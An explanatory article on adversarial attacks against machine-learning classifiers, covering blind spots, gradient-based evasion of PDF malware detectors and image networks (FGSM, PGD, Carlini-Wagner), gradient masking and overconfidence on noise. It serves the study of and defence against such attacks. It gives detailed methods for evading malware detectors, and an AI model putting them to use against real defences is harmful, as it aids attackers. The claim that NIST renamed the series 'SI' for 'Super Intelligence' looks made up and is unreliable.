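# Adversarial attacks on the blind spots of machine-learning systems beyond their training data

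## What is a blind spot in a learned model, and what can an attacker do with it?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of how to defend against them. To build a system such as a spam filter or a robot's vision system, engineers collect examples, label each with the right answer, and let an algorithm adjust a mathematical function until its outputs fit the labels. The finished function gives an output for every possible input, including the vast majority that resemble none of the examples, and an attacker can search these for errors.

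An attacker can alter an input so that a trained model errs (an evasion attack), or add or alter training examples (a poisoning attack). Some attacks work only because the input lies where the model had few or no training examples, while others would work just as well on inputs similar to the training data. This difference matters because a defence that rejects unfamiliar inputs won't stop an attack whose inputs look familiar.

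*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of more than a decade of research on adversarial attacks, dates the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied attacks on spam filters. Lowd and Meek studied the same problem in 2005. The filters were linear, meaning that they added up a weight for each word in an email, and a spammer could get past them by changing a few well-chosen words while keeping the message readable. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues asked more broadly whether machine learning could be secure at all, and sorted attacks into those on training and those on the finished model. The field drew wide attention only around 2014, after researchers showed that changes too small to see could make deep networks misclassify a photograph.

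### From examples to a score

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked several classifiers that detect malicious PDF files. Each detector takes as input a list x of about a hundred numbers, which are the counts of PDF keywords such as /Comment and /OpenAction in the file. It computes a score g(x) and labels the file malicious if the score is zero or higher, and legitimate otherwise.

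With more than two classes, the model usually produces one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The largest probability is the model's confidence. The probabilities always add up to one, and the list of classes has no entry for "none of these", so the model divides all the probability among the listed classes, even for a picture of television static.

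Training needs a measure of how bad an output is, the loss. A common choice for two classes is log(1 + e^(−y·g(x))), where y is +1 for a malicious file and −1 for a legitimate one. A score of 5 then costs about 0.007 if the file really is malicious and about 5.007 if it is harmless. The training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters w, to make the average over all n training examples small:

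L(w) = (1/n) · Σᵢ loss(g(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Statisticians treat the examples as draws from a probability distribution, the training distribution, whose density at an input x is p(x). The density is high where ordinary files cluster and close to zero for combinations of keywords that rarely occur. Most of learning theory assumes stationarity, which means that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. If that holds, low loss on a fresh sample is good evidence of low loss in use. It does not hold for a malware detector, because an attacker chooses the inputs.

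### Why training hardly touches the empty regions

Any region A of the input space adds to the expected loss at most the probability that a natural input falls in A, multiplied by the worst loss anywhere in A. If one file in a million falls there and the worst loss is 10, the detector can be wrong about every point in A and add at most 0.00001 to its expected loss. On an actual training set, the contribution is often exactly zero, since A probably contains no training examples, and minimising L(w) then does not favour one label for A over another. A test set from the same distribution won't expose the problem either, because it too has nothing in A.

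Regions without training data make up nearly the whole input space. Biggio and colleagues capped each keyword count at 100, so with a hundred keywords there are roughly 10^200 possible lists of counts, while each of their training sets held 500 files.

Far from the training data, the score depends mostly on the form of the model. A linear detector's score continues along the same straight-line trend. Another detector in the PDF study, a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, adds up bumps centred on training examples, plus a constant b. Far from every example, the bumps shrink towards zero and the score approaches b. If b is negative, the detector labels any file far enough from the training examples as benign.

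High confidence also doesn't mean that an input is familiar. When a classifier estimates the probability of a class *given* the input, the overall rarity of the input cancels out by Bayes' rule. Suppose a bizarre file has a density of 10^−30 among malicious files and 10^−33 among legitimate ones, and both kinds are equally common. An ideal classifier would call it malicious with 99.9% confidence, although practically no such file exists. Biggio and colleagues make the same point about their score g(x), which leaves out the evidence about p(x), and they describe its value in near-empty regions as "relatively unconstrained".

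### Three uses of one term

In Biggio and Roli's sense, a blind spot is a region with little or no training data where the model still gives a definite and often wrong answer. They call attack inputs in such regions, far from the training data, "blind-spot evasion points". Training can assign these regions to any class without substantially increasing the loss, which they regard as a simple consequence of the stationarity assumption. Earlier papers used the phrase "blind spot" more loosely.

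Biggio and colleagues (2013) defined blind spots as regions of low p(x) that the detector classifies as legitimate. The definition excludes low-p(x) regions classified as malicious, because a false alarm doesn't help an attacker smuggle in malware. They suggested penalising blind spots during training, so that the detector would accept only files closer to real legitimate ones. Malware would then have to imitate a legitimate document, which is hard for a file that must also carry a working exploit. They expected this change to cause more false alarms.

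The same paper, one of the founding papers on evasion, also describes blind spots as risky for the attacker. An attacker who cannot see inside the detector may train a surrogate model to imitate it and attack the surrogate instead. In a region without training data, little constrains the two models to give similar scores, so a file that evades one may not evade the other. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term to their attack that pulls the file toward parts of the training distribution dense with legitimate examples.

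In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used "blind spots" to mean places right beside correctly classified images. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's label, and found a nearly invisible one for every sample they tried. They called the altered images adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times stronger made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the errors lie in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image seldom hits.

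They also wrote that the structure of these blind spots is "connected to the data distribution in a non-obvious way". In an experiment that supports this, they split the digit data into two halves with no image in common and trained networks on each half. A relatively large fraction of the adversarial examples made for a network trained on one half also misled networks trained on the other. If the errors were accidents of which images a network saw, there would be little reason for networks trained on different halves to share them.

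A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) blamed "fundamental blind spots in our training algorithms". They compared a trained classifier to a Potemkin village because it works well on natural data but fails at points that are improbable under the data distribution. They attributed this failure to neural networks responding to their inputs in a nearly linear way. In one test, a digit classifier got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

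Biggio and Roli describe the label a model gives to a region without training data as close to arbitrary. Goodfellow describes it as fairly predictable, because the model extends the trends it learned from the data in straight lines. The two accounts are compatible because the loss permits almost any label in such a region, but the algorithms normally used to minimise it label the region in a similar way each time. This helps attackers, since one attack can work against many models that extrapolate in similar ways. If the labels were arbitrary, an attacker would need to study each target separately.

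### Far from the data, just beside it, or in among another class

The attacks in the literature involve at least three kinds of blind spot, which call for different defences.

Random noise is the clearest example of an input that lies far from all data. Another is a PDF that contains every keyword a hundred times. A person would say that the noise belongs to none of the classes, so researchers call it a rubbish input, but the classifier must still assign it to one. Such inputs are blind spots in Biggio and Roli's strict sense, and a check on whether an input resembles the training data is most likely to catch them.

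An input can also lie a small step from real data, like Szegedy's altered digits. A person still sees the same digit and would call the model's new label a mistake. It is much less clear whether such an image has left the training distribution. Natural images seem to lie near the data manifold, a thin, low-dimensional surface in the space of all pixel values, so a tiny step can take an image off it. But every camera adds noise, and an image one grey level away from a natural photograph is not unusual.

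In the remaining situation, the attacker targets the model's internal features. A deep network turns an image into a list of these features before classifying it, and an attacker can sometimes make them match the features of another class. Biggio and Roli write that a secure learning algorithm can counter blind-spot points, but not inputs whose features are indistinguishable from those of training samples of another class, because no algorithm working from those features could tell them apart.

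One example is the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot. A deep network extracts features from the camera image, and a simpler classifier uses them to recognise 28 objects, such as cups and detergent bottles. One version of the classifier rejected any image whose features lay far from those of all the training examples. This helped only against small alterations, and it made the classifier somewhat less accurate on clean images. When the attacker could change the image more, the features of an altered detergent bottle fell among those of cups, so the rule did not reject it, even though its pixels were unusual and it still looked nothing like a cup.

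"Far from the training data" is therefore vague unless we specify the space in which distance is measured. Spammers began using a crude version of the same trick in 2005, when they put their message in an attached image. A filter that reads only text has no feature that distinguishes such an email from a legitimate one with a photo attached. The filter needs different features, since more training examples would not help. Biggio and Roli similarly argue that the iCub weakness calls for retraining or redesigning the network's deeper layers.

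### Goal, knowledge and capability

Whether an attacker can reach any of these places depends on what they want, know and can change. Biggio and Roli describe these three factors in a threat model that builds on the taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues.

An attacker may want to get something past the system without otherwise disrupting it (an integrity violation), make the system useless to its legitimate users (an availability violation), or extract private information from it (a privacy violation). The attack may target particular samples or any sample. The attacker may also need one specific wrong answer or be satisfied with any wrong answer. For example, making a system classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign is harder than making it classify the stop sign as anything else.

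Biggio and Roli write the attacker's knowledge as θ = (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X the set of features, f the learning algorithm and w the trained parameters. An attack that uses knowledge of all four is a white-box attack. An attacker who knows less can gather similar data, train a surrogate model and hope that an attack on the surrogate transfers, or also works on the target. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the outputs. Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone ever attacks with no knowledge. Someone attacking an animal classifier knows that it was trained on pictures of animals. And if a malware detector analyzes programs as they run, adding code that never executes will not change its output, so the attacker must at least find out what kind of feature matters.

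An attacker's capability depends on what they can alter and which changes are permitted. Altering the training data is called poisoning, while altering only the inputs to a finished model is called evasion. For images, researchers usually limit changes with a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed, measured either by the largest change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm) or by the Euclidean length of the whole change (ℓ2). PDFs need a different limit because removing an object tends to corrupt the file, while adding one is easy. Biggio and colleagues therefore let their attacker raise keyword counts but not lower them.

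Together, these pieces define an optimisation problem. The attacker starts with samples D, and Φ(D) is the set of all versions of them that the rules permit. A(D′, θ) measures how well a version D′ serves the attacker's goal, given the attacker's knowledge θ. The best attack is the D′ in Φ(D) that maximises A(D′, θ). Both evasion and poisoning fit this formula, although evaluating each D′ for poisoning requires retraining the model.

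The formula does not require the smallest successful change. Biggio and Roli say the main misconception about adversarial examples is that they should be minimal. Szegedy and colleagues looked for minimal changes because they were studying how sensitive networks are. A malware author will instead use the whole budget to get the most confident wrong answer available, because a file that only just crosses the boundary fails as soon as the defender tightens the threshold slightly.

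### Measuring security as a curve

Biggio and Roli recommend a security evaluation curve because a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of how a system performs under attack. The curve plots accuracy against attack strength, which can be a perturbation budget or a number of poisoned examples. At zero strength, it gives the ordinary test accuracy. In their example of two hypothetical classifiers, the one with higher test accuracy loses its lead as the attack grows stronger, so a buyer who compared only test accuracy would choose the less robust one.

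The PDF study contains early curves of this kind, inverted to show the share of malware that the detector misses. Biggio and colleagues set each detector to raise false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate files and allowed the attacker to add up to 50 keywords. Five to ten were enough to evade the linear detector almost every time. The RBF detector's miss rate rose more gradually as the attacker added keywords, and neural networks seemed much harder to evade than either.

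That last result came partly from a weakness in the attack. It followed the slope of the score downhill, but a neural network's score is nearly flat far from the decision boundary, so for many files the search never got started. The added pull toward legitimate files moved the search toward the training distribution, which made the attack stronger and shrank the networks' apparent advantage.

A security curve shows only how a model performs against the attack used to produce it, and a cleverer attack may lower it. Biggio and Roli give another example from the history of PDF malware detectors. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded for only 0.025% of malicious files against an RBF detector, and supposed that the detector's nonlinearity protected it. But their strategy suited linear detectors, and when they later used an attack designed for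 nonlinear ones, those detectors proved vulnerable. Researchers now call an attack that takes the defence into account an adaptive attack. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated budget, so an attack that hasn't been tried could lower it.

### The 2026 taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the same categories, much extended, in a draft taxonomy published on November 9, 2026, with comments open until December 18. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, Vassilev and three others, 2026), classifies attacks by the type of learning method, the stage of the system's life cycle at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Its keywords include evasion, data poisoning, privacy breach and abuse. It succeeds a 2025 edition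 of the same title by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues. The "AI" in the series name has been replaced by "SI", for "Super Intelligence".

The larger change is that the draft concentrates on attacks on agents and defenses against those attacks (NIST, 2026). Agents are systems in which a model takes actions such as running code or sending messages. The draft also has a separate index for agent attacks, alongside the general one, so that other documents can refer to each attack precisely.

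The draft's main categories don't distinguish attacks that leave the training distribution from attacks that stay within it. Evasion, for instance, includes both an image of pure noise and a malicious file whose keyword counts match those of a benign document.

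## How is a misleading input computed when the attacker can see the model?

An attacker who has a model's parameters can calculate how its score g would respond to any small change in the input x. They do this by computing the gradient, ∇g(x), which lists the rate at which g changes as each input feature increases. For a neural network, the backpropagation algorithm computes the whole gradient in one backward pass. Engineers use the same algorithm in training to adjust the parameters for fixed inputs, but the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input.

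Most attacks of this kind ignore the density p(x), so they do not control how far from the training data the search ends. One of the earliest, the 2013 attack on PDF malware detectors, had an optional term for keeping the input close to that data.

### Descending a malware detector's score

Biggio and colleagues started with a malicious file x⁰ and looked for the altered file with the lowest score that an attacker could afford:

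minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

For PDFs, d is the number of added keywords and d_max is the most the attacker may add. The search works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current point and scale it to length 1.
2. Move a fixed distance in the opposite direction, which lowers the score.
3. If the new point is more than d_max from x⁰, move it back to the edge of the permitted region.
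4. Repeat until a step barely improves the result.

Keyword counts are whole numbers, so in practice the attacker chooses the permitted whole-number change that best matches the gradient.

Computing a misleading input is almost trivial against a linear detector, because the gradient of its score, g(x) = w·x + b, is the weight vector w for every file. The attacker adds the keyword that lowers the score most until its count reaches the cap of 100, then moves to the next best. In most cases the best keyword was /Linearized.

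With a nonlinear detector, the slope varies from place to place, and the descent can stall before the file is classified as legitimate. If the detector's boundary closes tightly around the known malware and everything outside counts as legitimate, the attacker only has to move the file away from the malware, even into a region with no training data. If the boundary instead closes around the legitimate files, the descent may drift into a region where p(x) is near zero, reach a plateau where the score no longer changes, and stop with the file still labelled malicious.

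With the pull toward legitimate files that Biggio and colleagues added to prevent this, the attacker minimises

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) · Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n legitimate files xᵢ and estimates how densely they cluster around x. In the PDF study, k was e^(−distance/h) with h = 10, so a legitimate file ten keywords away contributed 0.37 to the sum and one fifty keywords away contributed 0.007. The number λ sets the strength of the pull, and λ = 0 gives plain descent. The study called this the mimicry component, after a trick in which intruders disguise malicious network traffic as normal.

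In a small demonstration of the effect, the target was a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s. Plain descent soon turned a 3 into an image that the classifier labelled 7 but that looked only faintly like one. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

### What the PDF experiment showed about leaving the data

For the main experiment, Biggio and colleagues took 500 malicious PDFs from Contagio, a public malware collection, and 500 benign ones from the web. They randomly split the files into equal training and test sets five times and averaged the results. The attacker added keywords by appending a new version of the document.

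The density term (λ = 500) made the attack less successful against the linear detectors, because it diverted the search from the steepest path. Plain descent had evaded these detectors with 5 to 10 added keywords. For an RBF detector, whose score flattens away from its training examples, the term raised the evasion rate significantly in at least one setting. It helped most against the neural networks, where plain descent had stalled.

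Moving outside the training data does not always help the attacker. A linear detector's score keeps falling in the same direction however strange the file becomes, so the attacker can keep changing the file in that direction. Where a detector's score flattens out, the attacker can lower it more reliably by mimicking legitimate files. A check for unfamiliar inputs would be more likely to catch the attack on the linear detector than the mimicry attack.

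The neural-network result supports this lesson less strongly than it seems to, because part of the trouble was numerical. The network's output was g = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), where h is the raw score before this last squashing step. By the chain rule, every entry of the gradient contains the factor g(1 − g). This factor is 0.25 when g is 0.5, but only about 0.0001 when g is 0.9999 and the file is classified as malicious with near certainty. A step then hardly changes g, and a search that stops when progress is slow will stop almost at once. Because g increases with h, the attacker could have descended h instead, which would have removed this factor without using p(x). This might not have prevented every stall, because the network's hidden units squash their inputs in the same way.

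Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found a similar problem in image classifiers. For one commonly used objective, the average gradient was about 2^(−20) around the clean image and 2^(−1) at the nearest adversarial example, roughly half a million times larger. Their best attacks used logits, the raw class scores that go into the softmax. The softmax's squashing doesn't explain the RBF result, because an RBF detector has no such final step.

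### The smallest change that works

Szegedy and colleagues were studying how stable image classifiers are, and they posed a different problem. For an image x and a wrong label l of their choice, they looked for the smallest change r that would produce that label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Here f(x) is the label the network gives to x. A gradient method can't work with the condition on the label directly, because a label jumps from one value to another with no slope in between. They replaced it with a penalty and minimised

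c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is small when the network confidently gives the label l, and c sets how heavily the size of the change is penalised. They solved this with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses successive gradients to estimate how the function curves, and searched over c for a small change that still made the network give the label l. The procedure would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), but a neural network's loss is not, so a smaller change may exist.

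Tiny changes were already enough to make AlexNet, a network trained to classify photographs, label randomly chosen pictures "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 grey levels in an ordinary image file.

They also compared six classifiers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The average distortion needed to bring accuracy to zero ranged from 0.058, for a small neural network with a test error of 1.64%, to 0.14, for a linear classifier with a very heavy penalty on large weights. The linear classifier misclassified 20% of the test digits even without an attack.

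### One step along the sign of the gradient

Running L-BFGS for every image is slow. Goodfellow and colleagues found a faster method by capping the change to each pixel at ε and working out whether to increase or decrease its value.

Take a linear score first. If η is the change to the input, then

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

and only the last term depends on the attacker. It is a sum of products wᵢηᵢ, and each product is largest when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The best change is therefore η = ε·sign(w), where sign replaces every positive number with 1 and every negative number with −1.

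For a neural network with parameters θ, let J(θ, x, y) be the loss on input x with correct label y. Close to x, a straight-line approximation gives

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η·∇ₓJ

The gradient now plays the part that w played in the linear case, and the same argument gives

η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method, which needs one gradient calculation and no search. It ignores the size of each gradient entry because an ℓ∞ budget lets every pixel move by up to ε, however far the others move. The PDF attack instead limited the total number of added keywords, so the attacker did best by using every addition on the single most useful keyword. The choice of norm can therefore determine whether the best attack changes one feature or all of them.

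With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the method gave a simple softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%. The digit classifier mentioned earlier, which had 89.4% error and 97.6% confidence, was a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. People can still read the altered digits easily, because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network got 87.15% of the altered images wrong at ε = 0.1 and gave the incorrect labels an average probability of 96.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues had rescaled the CIFAR-10 images, so the two values of ε are not directly comparable.

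For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the straight-line argument is exact and no attack within the same ℓ∞ budget can do more damage. At ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error rate of a model that separated 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

### Why many small changes add up

Suppose a linear model has 784 inputs, one for each pixel in an MNIST digit, and each weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, with some of each. If an attacker changes every pixel by ε = 0.1 in the direction that lowers the score, each change lowers it by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and together they lower it by 784 × 0.005 = 3.92.

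If each pixel instead moves by the same amount in a random direction, each still changes the score by 0.005, but about half raise it and half lower it, so the changes mostly cancel. The average total change is zero, with a standard deviation of 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. The aligned change is 28 standard deviations from that average, so random noise would in practice never produce it.

Suppose the score started at 2, which the logistic formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts to 88% confidence in the right class. The aligned change lowers the score to −1.92, which makes the model 87% confident in the wrong class. If the signs are random instead, the model is still 85% confident in the right class even when the resulting score is two standard deviations below average.

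The gap widens as the number of inputs n grows, because the aligned change is proportional to n and the random one to √n:

| Input | n | Aligned change | Standard deviation with random signs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 grey pixels | 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 |
| MNIST digit, 28 × 28 | 784 | 3.92 | 0.14 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 photo, 32 × 32 in colour | 3,072 | 15.4 | 0.28 | 55 |
| Larger photo, 299 × 299 in colour | 268,203 | 1,341 | 2.6 | 518 |

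The absolute numbers in the bottom row are probably too high, since a model with more inputs may well have smaller weights. If the weight vector instead keeps its Euclidean length from the MNIST example, 1.4, random signs change the score with a standard deviation of 0.14 at every input size, while the aligned change still grows with √n and reaches about 72 for the large photo. In both cases, the ratio of the aligned change to the random standard deviation is √n if the weights are similar in size. If a few weights are much larger than the rest, the ratio is smaller, because most pixels then add little.

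This accumulation of small effects across many pixels explains how a change too small to notice in any one pixel can overturn a confident answer, even if the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed is not the whole cause of adversarial examples.

### Repeating the step

A deep network is only roughly linear, so the gradient at the original image becomes less reliable as the attacker changes the image. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) replaced the single large step with many small ones and recomputed the gradient each time. Each step changed every pixel by 1, on a scale of 0 to 255, and then clipped the result to keep each pixel within ε of its original value. For ε = 16, the attack took 20 steps.

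They compared the methods on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Even at the smallest ε, the one-step method halved the accuracy of Inception v3, a widely used classifier. Raising ε made little further difference until it reached 32, and at the largest settings the method mostly added so much noise that people couldn't recognise the picture either. The repeated version made finer changes, kept the picture recognisable and fooled the classifier more often for every ε below 48. A variant steered each image toward the class that the network considered least likely. This produced stranger mistakes, such as labelling a dog an airplane, and turned most correct classifications into wrong ones even at fairly small ε.

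The general form of this attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π moves the result back to the nearest point within the budget. The attacker here climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within the budget, and sometimes restarted from several. On MNIST they used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. Apart from the sign and the random start, this closely resembles the 2013 PDF attack, which also took a fixed step and then projected. Biggio and Roli point out that researchers on deep networks rediscovered the method independently.

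Repeating the step matters most against a model that already resists the one-step attack. On a standard MNIST network, one step cut accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, so more steps could lower it only a little further. Mądry and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained on attacked images. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% after one-step attacks, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20. Testing with only the one-step attack would have overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by at least ten percentage points.

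PGD could still get stuck at a poor local maximum, where no small move raises the loss but a better point exists elsewhere. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended about as far apart as randomly chosen points within the budget, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist. The experiment also suggests that a small neighbourhood around a familiar image can contain many separate errors.

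### Smallest change or most confident error

All these attacks trade the size of the change against the strength of the error. A minimal-change attack, like Szegedy's, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. A maximum-confidence attack, like the 2013 attack or PGD, limits the size of the change and looks for the worst error within that limit.

In the 784-pixel example, where the score starts at 2, a change of 0.051 per pixel is enough to bring it to zero. A minimal-change attack would stop there, on the boundary. A maximum-confidence attack with a budget of 0.1 per pixel would lower the score to −1.92. If the defender then moved the threshold from 0 to −0.5, the minimal-change attack would fail, but the maximum-confidence attack would still work.

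Carlini and Wagner built an attack that can do either. It minimises the size of the change plus c times

max(largest other logit − target logit, −κ)

where the target is the wrong class that the attacker has chosen. With κ = 0, the penalty disappears as soon as the target class draws level with its closest rival. With κ = 10, the search continues to benefit until the target's logit is 10 higher, which makes the target about 22,000 times as probable as any other class. They compared seven versions of the penalty, and the best found changes about a third the size of those found by the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss, which earlier work had recommended most often.

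Biggio and Roli, who favour confident attacks for testing security, add that minimal changes support guarantees only about an average level of perturbation, and that several defences that withstood minimal changes failed against confident attacks. The objection about averages applies if an evaluator reports only the mean or median change. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) instead records the smallest successful change for every image. The share of correctly classified images that need a change larger than ε is the robust accuracy at ε, so these distances give the whole security curve. A fixed-budget attack gives one point on that curve and must be run again for each new ε. The distances do not measure how confident the errors become when the attacker can make larger changes than necessary, and confidence matters if the attack must still work after the threshold changes or on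 another model.

### When the search fails

A successful attack proves that an error exists, but a failed one may only mean that the search was poor, as with the neural networks in the PDF study. For example, defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened output probabilities of an earlier one, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks then fooled distilled networks on every image tested.

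Researchers call the general problem gradient masking, meaning that the local gradient does not usefully point toward the nearest adversarial example. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes it as one of the most common reasons a defence looks effective and later breaks. One test is to plot the loss over a two-dimensional slice of the input space, with one axis pointing toward a known adversarial example and the other in a random perpendicular direction. For the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence, the plot was full of spikes and local minima that plain gradient descent was very unlikely to get past. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, 2021) offers six automatic checks for searches that fail in similar ways.

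An attack's strength can also depend on the software that implements it. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of gradient attacks, allowing each 2,000 passes through the network per image. They scored each implementation by how close its changes came to the smallest found by any of them, with 100% meaning a match. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit, a version of PGD that adapts its step size scored 97.5%, while the fast gradient sign method scored about 63%. With a limit on the total change to all pixels, adaptive PGD scored 91% in its original code but 26% in another library, whose default of five random starts used up the 2,000 passes too soon. No implementation reached 100%, so running several attacks and keeping the most damaging result for each image gives a more reliable estimate of robust accuracy than relying on a single attack.

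## Why are models confident about inputs unlike anything they were trained on?

The gradient attacks described so far start from a real file or photograph, but an attacker can also start from random static. Some networks classify static with high confidence even before anyone alters it, because their scores keep changing, often linearly, as inputs move beyond the training data.

### Scores that grow along a straight line

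Many neural networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Inside each region, every class score is a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant, so it changes at a steady rate in any given direction. A score that seems to curve is made of many small linear pieces that meet at slight angles.

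Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, tested how more training data affects such a network. They fitted x² between −3 and 3 with networks of twelve hidden units, which can bend in at most twelve places. Going from 5 training points to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly because the bends moved to better places. Beyond the outermost bend, the network continues in a straight line, however much data it is trained on between −3 and 3. If that line leaves the point (3, 9) with a slope of 6, it reaches 51 at x = 10, where the true value is 100.

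In a classifier, a growing lead for one class means growing confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost every input x, multiplying all its features by a large enough number α brings the confidence in some class as close to 100% as one likes. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical feature weights within a region, which should hold for practically any normally trained network. The proof goes as follows:

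1. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points stays inside it. A ray from the origin that leaves a region can therefore never re-enter it. Since the number of regions is finite, the ray eventually stays in one region forever.
2. In that region, the score of class k along the ray is sₖα + aₖ, where sₖ and aₖ are constants.
3. For almost every direction, one class has the steepest slope. Its lead over every other class ends up growing in proportion to α, and the softmax turns a growing lead into a probability that approaches 1.

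Suppose there are two classes, with scores 2α + 1 and 1.5α + 3. The difference between the scores is 0.5α − 2, so the softmax gives the first class a probability of 18% at α = 1, 95% at α = 10 and 99.97% at α = 20. A common remedy for overconfidence, temperature scaling, divides all scores by a constant before the softmax. Dividing by 10 only means that α must be larger to produce the same confidence, and the probability still reaches 99.99% at α = 200.

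Strictly, the theorem does not apply to images, because pixel values can't grow without limit. Hein and colleagues tested whether it still matters by multiplying random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was 1.5 for an MNIST network and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network. They then clipped the results back to the permitted pixel range. On every dataset, at least 98.7% of the clipped images still received more than 95% confidence. This is a narrow test, since multiplying by 8 and clipping sets nearly nine-tenths of the pixel values to the maximum.

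The proof also covers only networks with straight-line pieces, and many newer ones use smooth units such as GELU. In a test by Rocha and colleagues, a GELU network's output diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens towards zero on the other.

### Giving a classifier pure noise

Goodfellow and colleagues tested classifiers on rubbish inputs in which every pixel was drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They used 10,000 such inputs for the MNIST models and 1,000 for the CIFAR-10 models. They counted an error whenever a model gave any class a probability above 50%.

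| Model | Training data | Error rate on noise | Average confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate yes-or-no output per class | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression (a linear model) | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The linear model's result shows that a model doesn't have to be deep to be confident about unfamiliar inputs. Using a separate output for each digit helped somewhat because the outputs don't have to add up to one, so the model could give all ten digits low scores at once.

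These inputs lie very far from the training data. The MNIST models were trained on pixel values between 0 and 1, and about two-thirds of the values drawn from this distribution fall outside that range. When Hein and colleagues used smoothed noise within the range, their MNIST network's confidence averaged only 46%, although their CIFAR-10 network's still averaged 82.5%. Their networks also differed from Goodfellow's, so the pixel range may not explain the whole gap.

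An attacker can raise a model's confidence on noise by adjusting the pixels. When Hein and colleagues ran PGD from the noise images, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3, average confidence rose to 100% on all four datasets they tried.

An attacker can also choose which class the network predicts. With unmodified noise, almost half of the CIFAR-10 network's errors were predictions of "frog", and none were predictions of "airplane". Goodfellow and colleagues found that adding a single gradient step towards a chosen class produced that class 75.3% of the time on average, and 24.7% of the time for airplanes, the hardest class. If an attempt fails, the attacker can draw new noise and try again.

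Training a network on noise protects it only against the kind of noise used. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network to make no errors on Gaussian noise, but noise altered by a gradient step still fooled it. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to spread its confidence evenly over the ten classes when given noise. It did so almost perfectly, but altering the noise with PGD brought its average confidence back up to 98.5%. The average stayed low, at 11.2%, only when they trained the network on noise that PGD had already altered.

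### What RBF networks gain and lose

RBF networks made no errors in the noise test because they respond only near stored points. Hein and colleagues analysed a version built from the same kind of bumps as the RBF malware detector, but without its constant b. The score of class k is:

fₖ(x) = Σₗ aₖₗ · e^(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

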